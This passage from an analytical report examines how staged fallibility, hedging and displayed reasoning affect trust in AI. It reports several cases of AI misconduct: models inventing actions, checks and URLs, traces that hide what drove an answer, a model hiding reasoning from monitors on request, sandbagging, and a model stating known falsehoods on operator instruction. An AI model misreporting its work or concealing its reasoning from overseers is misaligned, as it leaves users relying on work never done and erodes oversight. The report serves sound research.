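Neither the kitchen nor the LEGO experiment measured trust. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) measured both trust and obedience. Its 40 participants went to a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, and found only the friend's robot there. The robot either worked properly or carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then made four odd requests: to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it supplied.

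People who had seen the robot fail rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. Their willingness did depend on the type of request, such as whether they could undo the result. Obedience clearly did not collapse, but with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), reports the participants' explanations. Of the 40, 26 gave answers suggesting they had just followed instructions. Eight said they would not normally have acted that way or mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, and a few brought up Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. People might therefore be less obedient to a robot at home, where it doesn't have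 a university's authority.

Still, the gap between trust and obedience matters for anyone who hopes a few planted mistakes would keep users alert. Research on robots that guide people out of danger, which Mirnig and colleagues also review, found a similar gap. People thought much less of the robot after its first error, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time.

### Typos in a chat

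The easiest deliberate mistake for a chatbot to make is a typo. Only 18% of the 403 people surveyed in *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) could think of a situation in which a customer-service agent's typos might be useful. Earlier research supports the majority view. Westerman, Cross and Lindmark, for example, found that typos made a chat partner seem less intelligent and less socially attractive.

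Bluvstein and colleagues suspected that the result depends on whether the agent corrects its typos. In one experiment, 518 people chatted with a scripted agent that asked them personal questions. One version typed "helo" and "talking", then corrected them to "help" and "taking". A second version left the same typos uncorrected, and a third made none. The version that corrected itself averaged 4.07 on a 7-point scale of how human the agent seemed. The version with uncorrected typos averaged 3.50, about the same as the one with no typos (3.45). Many people had overlooked the uncorrected typos, but excluding those people did not change the result.

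The researchers think a correction suggests someone who is paying attention and cares about the impression they make. The typos in their experiments were also neighbouring keys or swapped letters, which suggest fingers slipping on a keyboard. The visible self-editing described in the previous section relies on a similar impression, but these experiments were far larger, so they are much stronger evidence that it can work.

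A company might hope to benefit from deliberate mistakes while admitting that the agent is a chatbot. Bluvstein and colleagues tested this by showing 386 people the same greeting and varying what people were told about its sender. The scores show how human the agent seemed, out of 7.

| What participants learned about the agent | No typo | Corrected typo |
|---|---|---|
| It was an AI chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 |
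| Nothing about its identity | 3.14 | 4.97 |
| It was a new human employee | 3.78 | 5.30 |

Correcting a typo made a chatbot seem more human even when people knew it was a chatbot, though the gain was less than half as large as when they had to guess whether it was one. Bluvstein and colleagues conclude that companies can be open about using a chatbot and still benefit. The ratings support this, but as with Duplex's "um", disclosure corrects only the false belief that the agent is human. The corrected typo still gives the impression that the agent made a mistake, noticed it and fixed it.

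An agent that seems more human does not always seem more helpful. Across the three versions of this experiment, a corrected typo raised expected helpfulness from 4.10 to 4.59. In another experiment, which used a screenshot of a greeting, the increase was from 4.02 to 5.12. In both cases, people saw only the greeting. When 385 people held a conversation with the agent, the typos had no significant effect on how helpful it seemed (4.91 against 4.70). One possible reason, which the researchers point out, is that this agent was interviewing people, not solving their problems. Another is that a typo matters less once people have better evidence of how helpful the agent is.

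These experiments asked people whether they would take the agent's recommendation, and those who saw a corrected typo were fairly consistently more willing to do so. But nobody had to act on a recommendation that might be wrong, so the experiments didn't directly measure reliance.

### Mistakes that count against a machine

Errors in the substance of an answer, by contrast, can reduce trust. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people could earn money from accurate forecasts of outcomes such as business students' performance. They chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had first seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in an algorithm more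 quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

The choice affected what people earned, so this result is evidence about reliance, and it points in the opposite direction from the robot and typo results on liking. The studies differ in several ways. The algorithm's errors were failures at its only job, they could cost participants money, it did nothing to make up for them, and everyone knew it was a machine. No experiment has varied all of these factors together, so it is hard to say which matters most, but there is some evidence about each.

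The type of error probably matters a great deal. Bluvstein and colleagues found that people did not take typos as a sign of general incompetence, and suggest that this may be because everyone makes them. They caution that grammatical mistakes, false information or a larger number of errors might have different effects. A system that works with the same person every day would have to be especially careful about how many errors it makes. According to research that Salem and colleagues cite, many small errors may damage trust more severely, and for longer, than a single large one.

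Recovering from a mistake, for example with an apology or a refund, also helps. Mirnig and colleagues describe an online survey in which a service robot's mistake badly lowered people's opinion of it and of the service. An apology made the robot seem more competent and likeable. A refund made people more satisfied with the service, but they remained hesitant to use the robot again. In a second survey, recovery also softened people's judgments, but the effect depended on the task, the severity of the failure and the risk it created, so an apology that works for a mistyped word may do little for a wrong dose of medicine.

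People may even prefer a robot that handles its mistakes well to one that performs better. Robohub's *People favour expressive communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* reports that most users of a kitchen robot chose an expressive version that apologised and looked sad after an error, although it took 50% longer than a more reliable one. But the expressive robot also communicated more in general, so users may have chosen it for that and merely tolerated the error. If the robot looked sad only when it had detected a mistake, its expression would at least be a truthful and useful sign that it had detected one.

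Finally, people are more forgiving of errors when a system seems human. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (*Artificial Normality*, 2026) found in two experiments that minor errors seem more normal when a chatbot is human-like, which makes users less likely to look for the cause of an error or become dissatisfied. They recommend human-like design particularly for chatbots that run on large language models, because these are more likely to make errors.

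That recommendation makes sense for customer satisfaction, but it could be bad for calibrated trust. A user who excuses a chatbot's wrong delivery date as only human, instead of asking why it happened, may not learn that the chatbot cannot see the courier's records and that its dates need checking. The effect also has limits, since Crolic and colleagues found that human-like chatbots can leave angry customers less satisfied.

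### Passing for a person

In a Turing test, looking fallible is part of the task, and Turing's wrong sum was an early example. Later contests suggested that such mistakes can help a machine pass as human. *Normality and the Turing Test* describes tests in 2008 and 2012 in which perfect spelling often gave the machines away. After reviewing such tests, their organisers wrote that "the occasional spelling mistake seems to add human credibility".

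Large language models make this kind of imitation easy, because a designer can ask for it. The persona in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) was a young person who did not take the game too seriously, used slang and made spelling and grammar errors. The software also delayed the model's replies. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and a Llama model the persona of a "nerdy and introverted" 19-year-old who never ended a sentence with a full stop and usually replied in fewer than five words. Each of their judges had five minutes to chat with a model and a person at the same time, then chose which was human.

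In *Cultural Competence in Context*, a study in Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions from the description of the game given to human players, rather than writing a persona for it themselves. Judges put written questions to the model and a person and saw both answers at the same time, so response delays could not influence the judges.

| Test | Model | Share of verdicts that took the model for a human |
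|---|---|---|
| Judges chat with one partner, 2024 | GPT-4 with persona | 54% |
| Judges choose between a model and a person, 2025 | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Same test | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| Same test | Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Same test | Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| Judges choose between a model and a person, in Finnish, 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2 with its own instructions | 44% (47% were correct, the rest undecided) |

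The results are not fully comparable, because a judge who talks to only one partner has no real person to compare that partner with. *Who are you?* summarises an even larger one-partner game, in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players paired with a bot failed to identify it 40% of the time.

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success. Jones and Bergen delayed the model's replies both with and without the persona, so the humanlike delay cannot explain the difference. But the persona also changed the model's apparent age and knowledge, tone, vocabulary and message length, so the experiment does not show how much the careless punctuation contributed.

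Judges cited style in 27% of their reasons, with comments such as "they had a typo". Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who identified a partner as human because it lacked knowledge or made an error. Ignorance was therefore still a fairly good sign of a person in early 2025, which is why a model has to feign it to pass as human. Models can also underperform on purpose when researchers test their abilities, which safety researchers call sandbagging.

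Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a person. The Finnish results make this less convincing. Judges there went wrong most often when they relied on language, such as a missing comma or a casual word like "gonna", and this was the only strategy that led to significantly more wrong answers than right ones. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings or probed the known weaknesses of language models. If people look for casual language, a model can seem more human than a real person by being more consistently casual. The Finnish experiment had only 36 games, though, so it could have missed a moderate overall ability to spot the model.

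These tests measure whether people can tell a model from a person, not whether they trust the model. A judge might correctly identify the human and still prefer to get tax advice from the model.

### Typos as proof of a human writer

Some people make mistakes on purpose to show that they are not machines. NPR Illinois (2025) interviewed entrepreneurs who discussed putting deliberate errors in their emails. One of them, Luca Oake, dislikes other people's typos but writes "i" in lower case to make his emails seem more human, and has to override autocorrect to do it. According to Hindi's *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (2026), Nicole Ellison, an expert on online communication at the University of Michigan, told The Atlantic that a typo may suggest the sender cared enough to write the message themselves.

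This reverses the effort heuristic, since carelessness becomes evidence of work, but the evidence is weak. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a test in which people and several AI models chatted in groups, the people made about twice as many spelling errors as the models. If a message is equally likely to come from a person or a model, and a typo is twice as likely in a person's message, then seeing a typo raises the chance that a person wrote it from 50% to about 67%. But one of the models, a version of Qwen, made nearly as many errors as the people, so a typo would be almost no help in telling that model from a person. A designer can remove the difference altogether by instructing a model to misspell words.

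### Modesty as a manner

A system can also seem fallible without making a mistake, by saying that it might be wrong. This is staged modesty if the system uses phrases like "I could be mistaken" for effect, regardless of how likely it is to be right. Unlike a typo, a hedge is a claim about the answer itself, so it should more directly affect whether people use the answer.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...",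 had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so people reacted to how the doubt was worded as well as to the doubt itself.

Milder hedging can have the opposite effect on trust. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee had 156 people play a word-guessing game with advice from a language model. A medium level of expressed uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than either a high or a low level. A company seeking trust might therefore be tempted to make its chatbot sound moderately doubtful about every answer, whether the answer is almost certainly right or little better than a guess.

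In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that the hedging matched the model's confidence in each answer, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

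Staged modesty cannot provide the second improvement. A hedge on every answer, like a progress message that always appears, can at best correct users' average confidence. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges only 25, including 15 of the wrong ones. The hedged answers are wrong 60% of the time, and the plain ones only about 7% of the time (5 out of 75). Users could accept most of the plain answers and check the hedged ones.

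The check that works for a spoken "um" also works for hedges, and an outsider could run it without looking inside the model, using a large set of questions with known answers, similar to those users ask. If answers with and without hedges are wrong about equally often, the hedging is only a style of speech, whether or not anyone planned it. The test should also measure each subject separately. A chatbot that hedges every medical answer and no arithmetic could look well calibrated overall because medicine is harder, yet give patients no help in deciding which of its medical answers to check.

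## What does a model's displayed reasoning do to trust, and does it show real work?

People are somewhat more likely to follow an AI system's advice when they can read its reasoning, even when they know something important that the system does not. The displayed reasoning is usually text the model wrote, or a summary of it, so it is better evidence of work than a progress bar run by a timer. But the text can leave out what decided the answer, and on easy questions it can show deliberation that continues long after the model has settled on an answer. Models also sometimes report checks and searches they never carried out, although recent models do this less in their developers' own tests.

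### What appears on screen while a model "thinks"

Some assistants show the raw reasoning trace as the model writes it, a practice DeepSeek's R1 made familiar. These traces can be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small version of R1 that averages more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions.

Other assistants show a summary, which a second model may write. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show users what seems to be a summary and hide the raw trace. The shortest display is a status line, such as "thinking" or "searching the web", which may appear alone or above a summary.

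A summary can misreport the trace, and the trace can misreport the model. Users who see only the summary cannot check either.

In an experiment with 18 people, Felder and colleagues turned raw reasoning traces into labelled diagrams, which helped participants understand the model's written strategy more accurately and with less effort. The researchers do not claim that the written strategy matches the computation that produced the answer.

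### Hiring with an AI adviser

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how displayed reasoning affects people's decisions. Playing hiring managers, 752 participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged 40 new candidates for $0.075 per correct decision. For each candidate, they made a first decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made a final decision.

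For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. The formula that determined the correct decisions gave this rating more weight than either of the others.

One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group read one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third group read three lines.

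| | Spinner only | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participants knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Extensive reasoning raised agreement with the AI by 2.0 points when participants and the AI had the same information, and by 4.4 points when participants had a good reason to overrule it. The paper calls this increased trust, but agreement here is closer to what this report calls reliance, because participants were making decisions for money.

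Brief reasoning worked about as well as extensive reasoning. This resembles the labor illusion experiments, in which showing the search mattered regardless of how many sites were searched. It fits less well with what Steyvers and colleagues found, described in the previous section, that longer explanations made people more confident. The explanations in the hiring experiment all supported the same recommendation, so the second and third lines of reasoning may have added little.

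Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that displayed reasoning "crowds out" what people know. The agreement figures are better evidence for this than the accuracy figures. The accuracy gain is the difference between the first 20 candidates and the last 20. Displayed reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20, where following the AI was usually sensible, so part of their smaller gain could come from a higher starting point.

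The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of how it was shown. The researchers extracted and edited Gemini's reasoning, then displayed it word by word at 20 words per second, partly to create a sense of "deliberation". That animation was staged effort by the definition used here. The group with the spinner had no text to watch, so some of the extra agreement may have come from seeing words appear. Adding a fourth group that saw the finished reasoning all at once would have allowed the researchers to measure how much.

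### When half the answers are wrong

An increase in agreement does little harm if the AI is nearly always right. Palod and colleagues tested people with AI answers that were wrong half the time. They gave each participant, a high-school graduate, eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek R1. They chose problems that people could follow but mostly could not solve. Participants earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

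About 25 people saw each kind of display. The one-sided explanation, which another model (DeepSeek V3) wrote afterwards, argued for the answer. The two-sided explanation gave arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
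| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table, people who saw the raw trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. This does not support the claim in Palod and colleagues' abstract that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are right. If these figures are reliable, the trace helped a little. The two-sided explanation looks better still for avoiding errors, because people accepted the fewest wrong answers with it.

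However, these figures may not be reliable. Each percentage in the two middle columns is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between any two of them has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and more given that each person made several judgments. Only the rise from 60.4% to 75.0% is that large. The experiment does clearly show that people did poorly with every display. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and no display got them much past 60%.

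Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the raw traces. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer. People therefore cannot tell from a feeling of understanding whether an explanation is genuine. Palod and colleagues cite a similar finding by Sharma and others, that people who saw one answer at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

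Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the raw trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they were right 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. This difference doesn't establish that convincing traces mislead people, because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and some may have called it helpful because they had just agreed with the answer.

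A display can also lower trust without reducing reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that answers questions about research papers, breaking each answer into claims and linking each claim to its evidence. The 26 participants used both this interface and an ordinary one. They trusted the language model significantly less with the evidence display, but relied on it about as much (p = 0.313). With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Still, it is another reason to doubt that trust ratings predict how carefully people check answers.

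### Does the trace mention a planted hint?

Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. They test this by introducing a factor that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it, because nobody has a complete record of the model's reasoning to compare the trace with.

In the usual test, a researcher asks a model a set of multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that favours option B. The interesting cases are those where the model now switches to B. If the hint caused the switch, a faithful trace should mention it:

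faithfulness = traces that mention the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed.

Researchers have to estimate how many answers the hint changed, because models sometimes give a different answer when asked the same question again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 answers out of 100 switch to B with the hint and 6 switch when the researcher asks again without it. The hint then accounts for about 24 switches. If 12 traces mention the hint, faithfulness is about 12 out of 24, or 50%. Dividing by all 30 switches would give 40%, which understates the model's faithfulness.

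In a second test, the researcher cuts the trace short or inserts an error, then checks whether the final answer changes. If it often stays the same, the answer did not depend on the written steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reviews experiments of both kinds from 2023 to 2025. In these experiments, models often acted on hints that never appeared in their traces, and often gave the same answer after researchers had damaged the steps.

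This problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a version of the hint test in which a second model reads the trace and judges whether a planted change influenced the answer. Across the full set of tests, which also covers other kinds of behaviour, such judgements were harder to make for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and some were nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length.

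The gap remained in a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in even its longer traces looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers to these questions did cite the planted information more often than its predecessor's, so someone who read only the answers would have learned more about this influence from Astra's than from the older model's.

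### Answers that are settled before the reasoning ends

A trace can also misrepresent when the model reached its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS in *Reasoning Theater*. At many points along each trace, they tried to determine the model's final answer in three ways. First, they used a probe, a small program trained to read the answer from the model's internal activity. Second, they cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately. Third, they had another model, the monitor, read the text so far and identify whether the reasoning had reached an answer and, if so, which one.

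If the probe can identify the answer long before the monitor can, the model has largely settled on it while still writing as if the question were open. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measured it by how differently the two accuracies changed as the trace went on:

performativity = average of |rise in probe accuracy − rise in monitor accuracy|.

A value near zero means the text and the model's internal state moved towards the answer together. R1 scored 0.417 on a general-knowledge test made up mostly of recall questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227 on the same tests, so its reasoning was less performative on the science questions but still noticeably so.

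Most of the text on the easy questions made little difference to the result. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident, they cut up to 80% of the tokens on the general-knowledge test and 30% on the science test, with similar accuracy. A user who watched the full trace would have seen the model deliberate at length over a question it could have answered near the start.

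This is an unusual kind of staged effort because no designer planned it and the model did spend computing power on every word. But the display misrepresents how uncertain the model was. On easy questions, a reader will often be wrong to take a long trace as a sign that the question was hard or the answer carefully weighed.

Changes of mind were more informative. The model backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation in its trace almost only in responses where the probe also found large shifts in its internal answer. The researchers got mixed results on whether the two happened at the same point, so a "wait, that's wrong" may not mark the exact moment of a change, but it does suggest that the model found the question difficult. The self-corrections in Zhou and Hu's chatbot gave users no such information, because software had added the mistakes to a finished reply.

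### Deciding to use a tool

A model's choice of action can be predicted even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two small open models would call a tool, such as a search function, from the models' internal activity just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it did not, the probe gave the first a higher score more than 90% of the time, for both models and on both sets of tasks.

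That alone does not prove that the model had already decided. A tool call is unlikely when the prompt offers no suitable tool, so a probe might predict the choice from the prompt without detecting any decision. To test this, the researchers calculated the average difference in internal activity between cases with and without a tool call, then added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model was working. At the strongest settings, this reversed the model's choice in 11% to 79% of cases when the model reasoned first. A similar change in an unrelated direction reversed none.

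When the researchers' intervention changed a model's choice, the reasoning text often adapted to the new choice. In one example, the user asked a model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model wrote that it could not play songs. After the intervention, it noted the same problem, then reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100. The trace contained a poor explanation for the tool call and no sign that the intervention had caused it.

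The reasoning may still affect the decision. The probe's reading before the reasoning began matched its reading at the end in a little over 80% of cases, and in some of the rest, the model probably changed course while it was reasoning. Both models were small by current standards, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In *Reasoning Theater*, larger models settled on answers to easy questions earlier than smaller ones, so we might expect early decisions to be at least as common in the larger systems people use, though nobody has shown this for tool use.

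### A trace can be useful without being complete

A reasoning trace can be worth reading even if it leaves out some of what shaped the answer. Futurism's *Scheming AI* describes a 2024 case in which a user asked OpenAI's o1-preview for references with links. The model's trace included the line "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The answer alone would have looked like the result of a search, but the trace showed that the links were made up.

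In OpenAI's tests, monitors given GPT-6 Astra's reasoning trace detected particular behaviours substantially better than monitors given only its actions and answers. Detection was also better when traces were longer.

Traces are likely to be most useful on hard tasks, because if a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps have to appear somewhere. OpenAI tested this by asking models to solve difficult maths problems secretly while they worked on software. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of Astra, almost always failed to solve some problems secretly that it could usually solve openly. *Reasoning Theater* likewise found that a model's written reasoning and its internal answer developed together mainly on hard questions.

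But models need to write out their steps for fewer and fewer tasks, and they have become better at writing whatever reasoning someone asks for. OpenAI gave models instructions for writing their reasoning traces, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one test, Astra had to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It filled its trace with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then gave the correct answer.

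That trace was produced on request, purely for display. It shows that a trace can look calm, fluent and orderly without having anything to do with the answer, but it doesn't show that Astra's ordinary traces are like this.

An overseer at the company can also check more than a customer can. The overseer can read the raw trace, compare it with logs of what the model did, and look for warning signs across thousands of conversations. The customer usually has one summary and no logs. Evidence that traces help overseers catch misbehaviour therefore gives customers little reason to trust an answer because its summary reads well.

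### Reports of work that never happened

A model can also falsely claim to have done something. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often made up actions it said it had taken for users. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it described running code, in one case on a laptop. When users questioned these claims, the model often made up more details to defend them.

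OpenAI now measures this directly. One test in the GPT-6 card gives the model coding tasks and counts misleading statements in its final message, including false claims that it completed an action, had access to a tool, verified something or is still working in the background. Another gives the model a task that needs a web search when the search tool isn't working, and counts how often the final message fails to say so. The table shows how many times higher the older model's failure rate was.

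| Models compared | False reports in coding tasks | Unacknowledged broken search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 4 times | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | nearly 8 times | nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | more than 3 times | nearly 3 times |

These are large improvements, but a ratio doesn't show how common the problem still is. A fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. Failures should be rarer in normal use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it in its products. The last two rows come from slightly updated tests, so they do not show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra.

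OpenAI simulated everyday use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, which gives a rough idea of the problems that occur in real work. A monitor checked the results for 11 kinds of misbehaviour and flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most misbehaviour was minor, such as overstating confidence or success. False reports account for only some of these flags, so Astra's true rate of false reports should be well below 13.6%, unless the monitor missed many.

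Anthropic's models have improved too. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, against 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a company blog's summary of Fable 5's system card (Digital Applied, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, reports that false claims of completed tasks were less common than in previous models.

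However, according to the same card, Mythos 5.1 more often followed operator instructions to state things it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic does not give an example about effort, but an operator might ask for a harmless-looking sentence such as "I have double-checked this for you." A model that rarely invents checks on its own could still claim a check it had not done if an operator told it to.

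Promises about the future are harder for users to judge. An ordinary chatbot that writes "I'll keep working on this and get back to you" may have no process running after the message ends. But in September 2026, OpenAI launched always-on agents, called dots, which have their own cloud computers. Whether the promise is true can now depend on the product. Users can't tell from the wording, but they could tell from a visible list of running jobs.

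Whether such statements count as lies depends on intent, which is hard to establish. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports on 16 models that worked as agents in a shared online project for dozens to hundreds of hours each. The agents made many false statements that made their own work look better. The organisers never found an agent that stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so. This is only weak evidence that the agents did not intend to deceive, because a reasoning trace can leave out so much. Intent hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the work, since an invented test result is useless either way.

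### Does training for approval reward these claims?

Many chatbots are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers the second model scores highly. If raters like to read that a model checked its work but cannot see whether it did, a false claim of checking scores as well as a true one and takes less work.

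A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a false claim of checking adds *b* to an answer's score when the rater believes it and costs *c* when the rater catches it, which happens with probability *q*. The claim pays off on average if

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *c*, which is the same as *q* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If the penalty for a caught false claim is four times the reward for a believed one, raters have to catch more than 20% of false claims to make the expected reward for them negative. Raters would catch nearly all false claims like "I ran the tests" if they had the log, but might catch almost none if they had only the answer.

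The mechanism is plausible, and the experiments on perceived effort earlier in this report suggest that raters would be tempted. There is little direct evidence that it causes false reports. Palod and colleagues speculate that training for user satisfaction makes models' explanations overly persuasive, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

Human approval is only one possible cause of misleading reasoning traces. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that training scores the answer, and a model can get the answer right without truthfully describing how it did so. A model trained with an automatic grader that checks only the final number could therefore still misdescribe its work, even if no human ever saw the text.

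Halstead and Westover suggest that a different part of training may be responsible. They asked o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written, which it couldn't do, and it sometimes claimed that it had. They argue that this could result from deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to reason about its written rules before answering. This is still a hypothesis, and they also offer alternative explanations and propose experiments to tell them apart.

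Transluce pointed to a cause unrelated to rewards. The system removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation after each reply, so when a user asked how the model had obtained a result, it no longer had a record of that reasoning. Making up a story was then the easiest way to give a specific answer. Models also learn from a great deal of human writing in which people report, usually truthfully, that they ran a test or checked a figure. A model that imitates this writing may make the same claims without having done the work.

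A reward for visible work can also distort what a model does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a test for a behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which its researchers had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as deceptive. A log of such a conversation would contain a real tool call, so an overseer may need to check both that the tool ran and that the call contributed to the answer.

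The recent improvements show that training does not inevitably produce false reports. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout the process, from selecting training data to grading answers. It changed so much at once that we can't tell which cause of false reports mattered most. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. Raters would see only the answers from the first copy, but both the answers and the logs from the second. If rater approval is a major cause, the first copy should claim more checks that it never ran.

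## Can an artificial delay help the user?

An added delay can help people who use it to think, because they then have their own answer to compare with the system's. Some experiments suggest that these delays make people less likely to follow wrong advice. However, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from waiting and how much from thinking first. A system can also ask people to think without pretending to be busy.

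Designers call this kind of delay positive friction, meaning a small, deliberate slowdown that interrupts automatic responses and encourages careful thought. Tan and colleagues point to older research on timing that supports the idea. People tend to match a computer's pace, so very short waits can rush them into errors, while moderate waits help them stay in control. These benefits don't depend on the delay making the answer seem better, as a longer wait did for participants in Tan and colleagues' own study.

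### Slow algorithms, good and bad

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) was motivated by decisions such as whether to consider someone for parole, where a careful judgment matters more than a quick response, but its experiments used much simpler visual recognition tasks. Participants did these tasks with advice from an algorithm, which responded more slowly for some of them than for others. Park's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports that people followed good algorithms more, and bad ones "somewhat less", when the algorithms were slow.

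If the delay had only made the algorithms look more careful, people should have followed the bad ones more too. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

The word "somewhat" matters because resisting bad advice is the main reason to add a delay. The task also suited a delay, since anyone can look at a picture and make an estimate while they wait. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule may have nothing to compare its answer with. Most chatbot users also need to spot the occasional mistake of a system that is usually right, which is different from telling a good algorithm from a bad one.

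### Wait, decide first, or ask for help

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested how people respond to the mistakes of a single system. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

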